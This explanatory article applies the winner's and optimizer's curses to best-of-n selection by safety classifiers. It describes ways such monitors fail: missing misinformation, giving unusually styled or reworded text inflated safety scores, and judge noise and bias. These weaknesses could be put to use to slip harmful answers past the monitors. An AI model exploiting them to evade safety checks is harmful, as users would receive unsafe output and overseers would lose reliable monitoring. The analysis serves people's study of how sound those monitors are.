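# Why choosing the safest-scoring candidate overstates how safe it is

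## What does it mean to pick the safest-scoring answer?

Best-of-n sampling can improve a language model's output without retraining it. A system draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. If the score measures safety, the method works as a protection against harmful output. A model that sometimes writes a dangerous answer will often write a harmless one too, given several attempts, and the scorer only has to rate that one highest.

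The scorer makes mistakes, and an answer it scores too high is more likely to be picked than an equally safe answer it scores accurately. On average, therefore, the picked answer's score is higher than its actual safety. Auction theorists call a version of this effect the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

### The procedure

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot to write a false news report about a bank collapse.

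1. The language model answers the prompt n times. Sampling is random, so the answers differ: one may refuse, another may be an obvious joke, and another may be a convincing false report. Each answer is a candidate.
2. A safety classifier, which is a learned model that scores how safe an answer is, gives every candidate a score. Higher means safer.
3. The system returns the candidate with the highest score, the winner, and discards the rest.

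The choice depends only on the order of the scores. But an operator may also use the winner's score itself, for instance by comparing it with a threshold for release or averaging the scores of many winners into a published safety rate.

Classifiers differ in what they output. Guard models like those compared in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) give a probability that the answer is unsafe, which can be subtracted from one to get a safety score. This score may not be calibrated, meaning it may not match how often such answers turn out to be safe. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a model that estimates the probability that a chatbot has broken a stated rule, such as a rule against offering financial advice. *GLiGuard* (2026) predicts categories of harm and signs of a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around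 a model's safety training), then uses fixed rules to combine these predictions into a verdict of harmful or harmless.

Some scores have no natural zero point and only have meaning in comparison with other scores. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for example, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers, and a preference model learned from those picks to give the less harmful answer the higher score. Another common approach is to prompt a general language model to act as a judge and rate each answer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tried a judge with a scale from 0 to 10 and found that its ratings clustered at the two ends. Such clustering can leave several candidates tied for the top score, and the system then needs another rule to choose between them.

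### True safety and false acceptances

An answer's true safety is the rating it would get from a trusted, more expensive judge, which in practice means human annotators or a stronger model. Either way, someone has to choose what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 answers that two Llama chat models gave under attack, and one annotator labelled them all under a written guideline. For requests about weapons or hacking, the guideline counts an answer as harmful if it complies by giving steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, it counts an answer as harmful only if there is a plausible harmful consequence. A different guideline would have given some of the same answers a different "true" safety.

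People also disagree when they apply the same instructions. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how successfully an attacker had gotten a model to say something bad, and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. Agreement among the four raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. So when people dispute an answer, some of what looks like classifier error is uncertainty about the correct label.

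A false acceptance is an answer that is harmful according to the trusted judgment but that the classifier passes as safe. Of the 1,040 answers, 48 were harmful according to Wan and colleagues' human labels. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 3 of them, HarmBench's classifier missed 21, and OpenAI's Moderation service missed 35. Many of these misses are due to the classifier's scope. Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. Other misses are due to the cutoff for counting an answer as harmful. With a judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, 4.6% of the answers counted as harmful at a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% did when only the maximum rating counted.

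Later classifiers still make errors. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests lightweight safety probes on many language models, and the best of them reaches an average F1 of 0.873 at recognising unsafe answers. (F1 combines the share of unsafe answers that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

Best-of-n compares the candidates with each other and needs no cutoff, so a badly placed cutoff doesn't affect its choice. Its mistakes come from harmful answers that score higher than harmless ones.

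### When all candidates are equally safe

The score of a candidate can be written as

S = T + E,

where T is its true safety and E is the error. True safety has a spread (standard deviation) of τ across the candidates, and the error has a spread of σ. A score is unbiased if it is right on average for candidates of any given true safety, which means that E averages zero at every level of T.

The effect of selection is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally safe, so that τ = 0. Suppose four answers each have a true safety of 70 on a scale of 100, and the errors in their scores are −6, +3, +11 and −8. The scores are then 64, 73, 81 and 62. Their average is 70, which matches their true safety, but the system returns the answer that scored 81, which is 11 points too high. The errors will be different on another prompt, but the winner will again be the candidate with the most positive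 error, because the candidates' scores differ only in their errors.

The largest of the n errors is never smaller than the error of the candidate the model wrote first, and sometimes it is larger. The first candidate's error averages zero, so the largest error averages more than zero, even though each score alone is unbiased. If someone picked a candidate before seeing any scores, its score would be right on average, so the bias comes from choosing by score. The overstatement is the size of this bias, which is the average of the winner's score minus its true safety.

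This argument requires only that the errors sometimes differ between candidates, not that they be independent or follow a bell curve. Such near-ties also occur in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, finds that a judge often picks a winner between two answers even when its own average ratings show little evidence of a real gap.

### A score that is too high and a choice that is wrong

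When four answers are equally safe, the winner's score is too high, but the winner is no worse a choice than the others. Whether the winner's score is too high is therefore a separate question from whether another candidate would have been a better choice.

Suppose answer A has a true safety of 80 and answer B has a true safety of 60. If A scores 92 and B scores 65, the system picks A, which is the safer answer, but its score is 12 points too high. If A scores 78 and B scores 85, the system picks B. B's score is 25 points too high, and the user gets an answer 20 points less safe than A.

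An operator who must return one of the candidates and wants the safest mainly needs the scores to rank them correctly. If the operator uses the score to decide whether to release the answer at all, the score itself must also be accurate.

How well the order can be trusted depends on how much of the variation in the scores is real. If the error is unrelated to true safety, the reliability

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

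gives the share of the variance of scores that is true safety. It is 0 when the candidates are equally safe and the scores differ only by error. For a classifier that made no errors it would be 1. The same classifier can therefore be reliable on one prompt and useless on another, depending on how much the candidates differ.

### Persistent error and occasion noise

Part of the classifier's error, called persistent error, is the same each time it scores a given text. The rest, called occasion noise, changes from one scoring to the next.

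Requests for fake news show how a scoring error can persist. A classifier without a misinformation category, such as the Moderation service that Wan and colleagues tested, has no basis for marking down a convincing false report that contains no threats or abuse, and scoring the report again will not change that. A refusal and the false report can then get nearly the same score, so something irrelevant to the harm, perhaps a violent word in the refusal, can determine which one is picked. Moderation does react to such words. It flagged 34 answers from one of the Llama models that the human labels did not count as harmful, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or weapons.

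*Rating Roulette* (2025) gives an example of occasion noise. It ran language-model judges three times on identical material from MT-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary multi-turn chat questions. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of the cases.

Other measurements show much less noise. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 judge models and reports agreement between repeated runs of 0.92 to 0.99 on MT-Bench and 0.84 to 0.98 on JudgeBench, where 1 is perfect agreement (Krippendorff's alpha). The smaller Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, whereas *Rating Roulette* reports 0.563 for its Qwen 3 judge on the same measure and benchmark, so the amount of noise seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the judge. For safety ratings, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with text and images, reran its judge three times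 on identical outputs and found very small deviations for most models. A classifier that involves no random sampling should give the same text practically the same score every time, in which case all of its error is persistent.

A stable score can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with near-perfect agreement between runs, changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench items and 36.7% of JudgeBench items when the two answers were swapped. Repeating the comparison in the same order would have revealed almost none of these changes.

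Persistent error can differ between candidates, and only those differences affect which one is selected. *Safety Reconstructed* attaches the same safe answer once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe prompt, and measures how far the unsafe probability rises. In best-of-n, all candidates answer the same prompt, so if an unsafe prompt lowered all their scores equally, the winner would not change. Wording, however, varies between candidates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) checks whether a judge gives the same evaluation to paraphrases and translations of one input. When it does not, two candidates with the same content can receive different errors, and the system will return the one whose wording gets the safer score. The same paper finds that judges often disagree on identical input, which suggests that much of the error comes from the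 particular judge rather than the difficulty of the text.

### Systems that rank by safety

Researchers were already ranking answers by safety in 2022. At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues drew 16 answers at a time from a model, ranked them by harmlessness and showed the two least harmful to people who were trying to provoke the model. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues built Sparrow, a chatbot that drew eight answers and returned the one with the highest combined score for human preference and following its rules.

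*Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores candidate answers using the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. A ranking model with fewer than 5 million parameters, trained to give safe answers a higher similarity to the prompt, compares each answer's numbers with those of the prompt. The system returns the answer with the highest similarity. The share of safe answers, averaged over two language models, was as follows.

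| Collection of harmful requests | Model's own most likely answer | Top-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| SorryBench | 65.3% | 76.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.6% | 39.0% |

These figures compare one choice with another, so they are evidence that ranking picks safer answers, but they don't measure whether the winners' scores were too high. The labels also have a weakness. The team used keywords to check the answers for its training data and for its test of safe against harmful answers, treating words such as "Sorry" and "unable" as signs of a safe answer and "sure" and "certainly" as signs of a harmful one. A ranker trained on such labels can learn to prefer the words used in refusals. The same keywords would also count an answer as safe if it apologised and then complied.

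*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, which selects among partial answers instead of waiting for complete ones. It extends many partial answers by 32 tokens (word pieces) at a time, keeps the most promising quarter and repeats. A learned cost model scores harmful content against a safety budget, and a partial answer that has used up its budget receives a heavy penalty. The reported safety rate, which is the share of answers that stay within the budget, rose from 29.5% to 91.0% for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and from 75.9% to 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, which does. Best-of-n with the same budget rule reached 65.7% on Alpaca with 500 candidates.

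However, the same cost model was used to train the search's helper network, guide the search and grade the results. The 100% figure describes S, and the experiment has no separate measurement of T to check it against. The "almost surely" in the title is limited in the same way, because the theorem is about the accumulated cost, which a learned model supplies in the experiments. If that model misses a type of harm, an answer can contain that harm and stay within the budget.

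*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an independent check. Its method draws 20 candidates and ranks them by r − λc, where r is a score for helpfulness, c is a learned safety cost and λ is the weight given to that cost. The team used 2,000 prompts to find the λ at which the expected cost just meets a chosen limit. They then graded the winners on 1,024 other prompts, using reward and cost models that took no part in the selection. By that measure, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. With λ at zero, the winners were highly harmful.

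Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the same winners from 1 to 10, and these ratings hardly changed as λ went from zero to well above its calibrated value. They attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, which seems to have rated general quality twice, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate grading models. That is plausible, but the separate cost model may also share errors with the cost model used to select the winners, which was trained on a dataset, BeaverTails, from the research group that released the grading models. Shared errors would make both models score the winners as safer than they are. The published results do not settle which explanation is right.

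## What did auctions and decision analysis learn about chosen winners?

Oil companies encountered the same overstatement decades before anyone ranked chatbot answers. They could also check their estimates independently, because a company that wins a drilling lease eventually drills and learns what the lease was worth.

### The highest estimate wins the lease

In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, the paper that coined the term "winner's curse". *Bidding Science Saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, includes Capen's recollection of the background. In the early 1960s the company won virtually everything it bid on at a Gulf of Mexico lease sale and then had budget trouble for a couple of years.

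In such a sale, each company submits one sealed bid for the right to drill on a tract, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The oil is worth roughly the same to whichever company extracts it. Economists call this a common value, as opposed to a private value, which is what an object is worth to one particular bidder (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). No company knows the common value in advance, so each relies on an estimate by its own experts.

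*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) explains that even if these estimates are unbiased, some will be far too high and others far too low, because it is hard to tell how much oil lies under a tract. Companies may bid somewhat less than their estimates, but those with high estimates will tend to bid more than those with low ones, so the winner is likely to be the company whose experts overestimated the most.

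A company's estimates can be correct on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the ones it wins. Capen, Clapp and Campbell proposed this as a hypothesis, and *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported it with a formal model that also covers much more general conditions.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the curse. In the harsher one, the winning bid exceeds the tract's value and the company loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the company's estimate, so the company is disappointed even if it makes a profit. The milder version corresponds to the overstatement in best-of-n.

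### How strong is the evidence from real auctions?

Capen, Clapp and Campbell found that the highest serious bid on a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

The winner's curse would produce large gaps between bids, but such gaps don't prove that the winners overpaid. Walls's *Winner's curse* gives more recent figures for deep-water leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Where at least two companies had bid since 2010, the winning bid was on average more than double the next one. These figures compare bids with other bids, not with what the tracts produced.

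Two studies that Thaler reviews examined how leases turned out and reached different conclusions about profits. Walter Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found that 62% were dry and only 22% were profitable. The average lease lost $192,128 in present value. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau studied the same sales using a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, and concluded that the companies had made money.

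Even so, Hendricks and colleagues found signs of overbidding. They calculated what each of 18 companies or consortiums would have earned if it had multiplied all its bids by a constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more with lower bids. Texaco's most profitable multiplier was 0.15.

Experiments give cleaner evidence, because the experimenter knows the true value. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. According to Thaler, each jar was worth $8.00. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than the jar was worth.

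### The bidder's remedy

Bidders can correct for this by basing their bids on the tract's expected value if their own estimate is the highest. This value is lower than the estimate, because winning is evidence that the estimate was too high.

For a simple case, suppose that n companies estimate the same tract, that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with spread σ, and that the highest estimate wins. Before the sale, a company has no reason to think that its error is positive. If its estimate is the highest of n, however, its error averages m_n σ. Here m_n, the expected maximum, is the average of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A company with an estimate of x and no other information about the tract should therefore expect a winning tract to be worth

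x − m_n σ.

Suppose the estimate is $50 million and σ is $10 million. Against one rival, m_n is 0.56 and the company should expect the tract to be worth $44.4 million if it wins. Against nine rivals, m_n is 1.54 and the expected value is $34.6 million. Against 49 rivals, it is about $27.5 million. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a bidder who wins against 50 others should feel "ill." The discount grows with the number of bidders because being the highest of 50 estimates is stronger evidence of a large error than being the higher of two.

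To make a profit, the company has to bid less than even this reduced value. Economists call bidding below the estimate "shading". How much to shade is hard to decide because the number of rivals has two opposite effects. With more rivals, a company has to bid closer to the expected value to win, but the expected value given a win is lower. John Kagel, an economist interviewed in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, says the second effect is stronger in oil auctions with more than two or three bidders, so companies should shade more as the number of bidders grows.

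Kagel and Dan Levin tested whether people do this in laboratory auctions. Thaler reports that small groups made 65.1% of the profit that fully rational bidders would have made. Groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction, while rational bidders would have made $4.68. Participants bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have bid more cautiously. In a related experiment, managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students.

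Another experiment that Thaler describes shows how easily people overlook what an accepted offer implies about value, even without rival bidders. A buyer makes an offer for a company that is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share to its owners, and would be worth 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the true value and accept any offer that at least matches it. If they accept $60, the company is worth at most $60 to them and $30 on average, which makes it worth an average of $45 to the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason, but over 90% of participants made one. When 69 students played 20 rounds with feedback, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

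After overbidding at the earlier sale, Atlantic at first overcorrected. For another Gulf sale soon afterwards, Campbell reduced the bids by about 30%, but the geologists had separately lowered their estimates of success and the geophysicists had reduced the size of the targets. The bids were so low that the company bought nothing. Campbell and Clapp then built a simulation of bidding, and the company eventually bid about 30% of its estimate, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Managers disliked the strategy because it won fewer leases.

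### An accurate bidder rarely wins

A bidder with an accurate estimate is also unlikely to win against many competitors. Suppose ten bidders each bid their estimate of a tract's value, and one of them knows the true value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate it. Arbuzov (2026) calculates in *Decision System Engineering* that the probability of this is (1/2)⁹, or one in 512, if the nine errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

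Differences in accuracy matter even when no bidder has perfect knowledge. In Arbuzov's simulation of ten bidders whose estimates had different amounts of noise, the most accurate bidder won 0.85% of the auctions, while the least accurate won 20.5% and overpaid the most when it won. These results assume that nobody shades (bids below their own estimate). A bidder who knew that its estimate was noisy would have reason to shade more than the others.

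### Disappointment without rivals

Decision analysts found the same effect in choices that involve no competition. In 1974 Keith Brown pointed it out for companies that consider many investment projects and fund only a few. Even if the revenue projections are unbiased across all the projects, the selected ones will tend to earn less than projected.

In 1984 Richard Harrison and James March studied postdecision surprise, the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the decision maker had expected. They showed that the surprise tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is great or there are many options. Thaler applies this to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its new professor will be, and the more likely that professor is to fall short of expectations.

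*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its current name and proved it in general. It defines an option's true value as the value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A real analysis might cost $50,000 when finding the true value would cost millions. A classifier's score is related in the same way to the more thorough judgment that defines true safety, so the proof can use S for the estimate and T for the true value.

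Let w be the option with the highest estimate, let b be the option that is truly best, and assume that every estimate is unbiased. The proof then takes three lines:

1. S_w ≥ S_b, because w has the highest estimate.
2. The average of S_b is T_b, because the estimate is unbiased and b is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be.
3. T_b ≥ T_w, because b is truly the best.

Together these show that the average of S_w is at least T_b, which is at least the average of T_w. On average, the winning estimate is therefore either too high or exactly right. It is exactly right only if the best option gets the highest estimate every time. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a similar proof.

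The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent, equally large or bell-shaped. It also gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem, because it shows that the average winning estimate is at least T_b, the most a perfect chooser could have obtained from the same options.

### Three options and a corrected number

In Smith and Winkler's first example, three options have the same true value, and their estimates are unbiased and independent, with errors that follow a bell curve. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, which is the expected disappointment from choosing that option.

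They then separated the true values by equal gaps, measured in standard deviations of the error. The disappointment shrank as the gaps grew, because the best option was more likely to win and needed less luck to do so. But the published figures were wrong. After a consultant, Tim Nieman, pointed out the problem, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation and issued a correction.

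| Gap between true values | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. The old figure matches the average amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the best option, but the best option wins only 73% of the time. The middle option, worth 1 less, wins about 22% of the time, and the worst, worth 2 less, wins about 5%. These wrong choices lower the chosen option's true value by an average of (0.22 × 1) + (0.05 × 2) = 0.32, and adding this to the old figure gives 0.54.

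The corrected figures show that the curse is not negligible even when the options clearly differ. At a gap of 2, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by a fifth of a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's notes, written 12 years after the correction, reproduce the old figures.

Smith and Winkler also considered errors that the options share. For example, when a study compares several ways to develop one oil field, every estimate may depend on the same guess about how much oil the field contains. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the errors are independent, the winning estimate is too high 75% of the time, and its average error is 5 points too high. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the winning estimate is too high half the time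 and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. Negatively correlated errors cause more disappointment than independent ones.

Their proposed remedy is Bayesian: combine each estimate with what was known about such options beforehand.

### From many bidders to one classifier

Arbuzov treats an auction, where many bidders estimate the value of one item, and best-of-n, where one scorer rates many candidates, as cases of the same rule, which selects the highest of several noisy estimates. If all the candidates are equally safe and their errors are independent and bell-shaped, the overstatement is m_n σ, the same amount by which the winning company overestimates the value of its tract.

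Smith and Winkler's theorem applies directly to best-of-n, with the candidates as options and the classifier's scores as estimates. The theorem requires unbiased scores, but a classifier that underrates most answers can still overrate the one that best-of-n selects. Similarly, in the coin-jar auctions, the average estimate was almost $3 too low, yet the winners still suffered the curse.

Averaging over many prompts also doesn't remove the effect. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a plan in which chance determines the situation and someone then picks the option that looks better. Averaging the estimated payoffs of the picked options overstates the plan's value, even though each pick was sensible given the information at the time. An operator who averages winners' scores into a published safety rate makes the same calculation, with prompts in place of situations. Adding prompts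 makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

A bidder's reasoning about the discount also applies to an operator, for whom the relevant figure is the safety to expect from a candidate given that it scored highest of n. This is lower than the candidate's score. A company that shades its bid either pays less for the tract or avoids buying it at a bad price, but an operator has no price to reduce. Kagel points out that if every bidder takes 30% off, the highest estimate still wins. Likewise, subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score leaves the winner unchanged. An operator who uses the lower figure can avoid releasing an answer that only seemed safe enough, but the discount doesn't help the operator find a safer one.

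In best-of-n, the classifier can also pick the wrong candidate, because candidates usually differ in true safety. This can't happen in a common-value auction, where every bidder is competing for the same tract and the oil is worth the same whoever wins, so only the price can be a mistake. The differences in safety also make selection useful, since a classifier with some accuracy will tend to pick safer answers, and they reduce the overstatement, as real differences do in Smith and Winkler's example.

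Noisy bidders have an advantage over accurate ones, and texts that a classifier scores less accurately have a similar advantage. Their scores are more often extreme, so they will be chosen more often than equally safe texts that the classifier scores more accurately. This could happen to texts whose style is rare in the classifier's training data.

The operator's problem in best-of-n is easier than a bidder's because it involves no strategic bidding. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that one bidder's behaviour in an auction can't be understood in isolation from that of the others. A company that correctly lowers its bids to allow for the winner's curse will win very few leases if its rivals don't do the same. Thaler suggests that such a company should explain the curse to its rivals so that they bid less too, which is what Capen, Clapp and Campbell did by publishing. According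 to Capen, their head of research called this "legalized collusion". In best-of-n, the candidates exist before the classifier scores them and don't change in response. The operator also knows n exactly and can discount the winner's score without losing anything to a competitor.

The assumption of independent errors carries over least well. Oil companies may use similar surveys, but each has its own experts, and their disagreements are visible in the bids. In best-of-n, one classifier scores every candidate, and it is likely to make similar errors on similar texts. Candidates for the same prompt often resemble each other, so they share part of the error, and that part can't affect which one wins. As in the example of the two options, this reduces the overstatement from selection, so m_n σ is too large if σ includes the shared error.

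However, the winner's score still contains the shared error. Smith and Winkler's example assumes that this error is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages out over many decisions. A classifier's persistent errors may not average out. If a classifier without a misinformation category scores convincing false news reports as safer than they are, it will do so on every request for them, and their scores will be too high even when the system picks a candidate at random.

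## How fast does the overstatement grow with the number of candidates?

When all n candidates are equally safe, the overstatement is m_n σ. Usually they differ, and the winner scores high partly because it is safer and partly because of a lucky error. If the scores follow a bell curve, both parts are easy to calculate.

### The formula for bell-shaped scores

Suppose true safety T follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with spread τ, and the error E follows a normal distribution with average zero and spread σ. Suppose also that T and E are unrelated and that the candidates are independent of each other.

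1. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the scores follow a bell curve with spread √(τ² + σ²). On average, the winner's score is higher than the average score by √(τ² + σ²) · m_n.
2. If a candidate scores some distance above average, its true safety is above average by w times that distance, on average, where w is the reliability τ²/(τ² + σ²). The system looks only at scores, so this holds for the winner too. Its true safety is above average by w · √(τ² + σ²) · m_n.
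3. The overstatement is the difference between these two gains, which is (1 − w) · √(τ² + σ²) · m_n, or σ² m_n / √(τ² + σ²).

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same formula for systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best one. Arbuzov writes the overstatement as m_n σ √(1 − w), the figure for equally safe candidates multiplied by a factor that depends only on reliability.

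With τ = σ = 1, the reliability is one half and the formula gives these averages:

| Candidates (n) | Expected maximum (m_n) | Gain in score | Gain in true safety | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

For example, if candidates average 60 on a 100-point scale, and true safety and scoring error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring of 16 candidates will score 85 on average, but its true safety will average 72.5.

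The overstatement grows slowly because a new candidate matters only if it beats all the earlier ones. The thousandth candidate has a one in a thousand chance of doing so. For large n, m_n grows roughly like √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. This approximation is too high for small n. For four candidates, it gives 1.67, but the correct value is 1.03. Doubling the expected maximum for 1,000 candidates would take more than ten billion candidates.

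The overstatement is the same share of the apparent gain, 1 − w, for every n. Going from 4 candidates to 1,000 roughly triples both the overstatement and the real gain. The overstatement doesn't multiply with each new candidate, because the winner's score contains only the winner's own error.

The overstatement might grow differently when selection runs over several rounds, since each round starts from the previous winner. Hu and Tang studied this with Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for a task. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, tested them on a small set of questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 test questions, versions adopted in the first round overstated their improvement by an average of 9.1 percentage points. After 11 to 20 rounds with the same questions, the total overstatement was only 13.6 points. Later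 versions overstated their gains less, possibly because they had to beat a current version whose own score was already too high.

The same experiments support the formula's split between real and false gains. Hu and Tang chose the best version on some questions and measured its advantage on others. Across nine settings, the formula predicted the real share of the apparent advantage with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of the versions' effects. With 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51% across settings. These rounds had at most four candidates, so they don't test how the overstatement grows with n.

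### Errors that candidates share

An error that all candidates for a prompt share can't change which one wins, as *Poolwise* (2026) also points out. The spreads τ and σ in the formula must therefore describe differences between candidates for the same prompt, and figures that combine many prompts can be misleading.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how large this difference can be. GPT-5 rated the quality of four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in its scores, and these differences can't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset, but only at 0.27 within a prompt. In the normal model, the reliability w is the square of the correlation, so the whole-dataset correlation gives 0.22,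 while the within-prompt correlation, which is the relevant one for selection, gives 0.07.

The formula also predicts how much such a judge should help. A perfect judge would improve true safety by τ m_n and an imperfect one by √w times that, so a judge with a correlation of 0.27 should capture about 27% of the possible improvement. The GPT-5 judge captured 21.0%.

Candidates can also share only part of their errors. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the unshared part has a spread of σ√(1 − ρ), and the overstatement for equally safe candidates is m_n σ √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the overstatement is half what it would be with independent errors, so 16 candidates have the overstatement of about three independent ones, and 1,000 have that of about 12. In the extreme case, some candidates are exact copies. If a model writes only four different answers, four times each, and the classifier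 always gives the same text the same score, the 16 candidates have the same overstatement as the four different answers.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, chose the best-scoring of eight configurations of one language model. They either tested all eight on the same 64 questions or gave each one 8 questions of its own. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the winner's score overstated its true accuracy by 3.5 percentage points with shared questions and 21.4 points with separate ones. Part of the gap exists because an 8-question test is noisier than a 64-question test. Sharing questions also reduces the overstatement, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Best-of-n is similar to the shared test in this way, since all candidates answer the same prompt.

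An operator can reduce σ by averaging the scores of several judges, but if they all overrate the same candidate, the average will too. Arbuzov calculates the effect for 20 equally good candidates. One judge overstates the winner by 2.09 log-odds units. Averaging ten judges reduces this to 0.66 if their persistent biases are unrelated, but only to 1.07 if those biases have a correlation of 0.9. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it below 0.89.

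### Measured growth in prompt selection

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured how the overstatement changes with the number of candidates. Its candidates were prompts instead of answers. Developers often write many prompts for a task, test them on a small set of labelled examples and report the winner's accuracy. The study did this for three text classification tasks with two small language models, using 1 to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 test examples.

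The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of examples. The formula predicts this when the prompts are about equally good, because the random error in a test score shrinks at the same rate. With 100 prompts and 100 examples, the winner's measured accuracy on Subj, which involves separating subjective from objective sentences, was 8.8 percentage points too high.

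By two estimates, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts generated by a language model added the least variety. Each counted as 0.017 to 0.041 of an independent candidate, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations.

The study's own count suggests that this correlation makes the overstatement smaller than it would be with independent candidates, although the study says it makes it larger. A pool that acts like three candidates should have a smaller overstatement than 100 independent candidates. The study's test of corrections also supports this. A correction based on the full number of prompts overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number worked well.

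The effective number of candidates may be too low. When a prompt's answers to 100 examples are scored right or wrong, the standard error of its accuracy is at most 0.05. Three or four independent candidates with errors of that size would produce an overstatement of about 0.05, less than the measured 0.088. Either the Subj pool was more varied than the estimates suggest, or the measured bias also has another source.

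### Real differences and tied scores

Real differences in safety between candidates reduce the overstatement, as they did in Smith and Winkler's example of three options. With σ = 1 and 16 candidates, the overstatement falls from 1.77 when τ = 0 to 0.79 when τ = 2.

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove a similar result without assuming a bell curve. They consider how far the winning score exceeds the true value of the best candidate, and show that this excess is largest when all candidates are equally good. If no error is larger than b in either direction and the best candidate leads by more than 2b, it always wins and the excess is zero.

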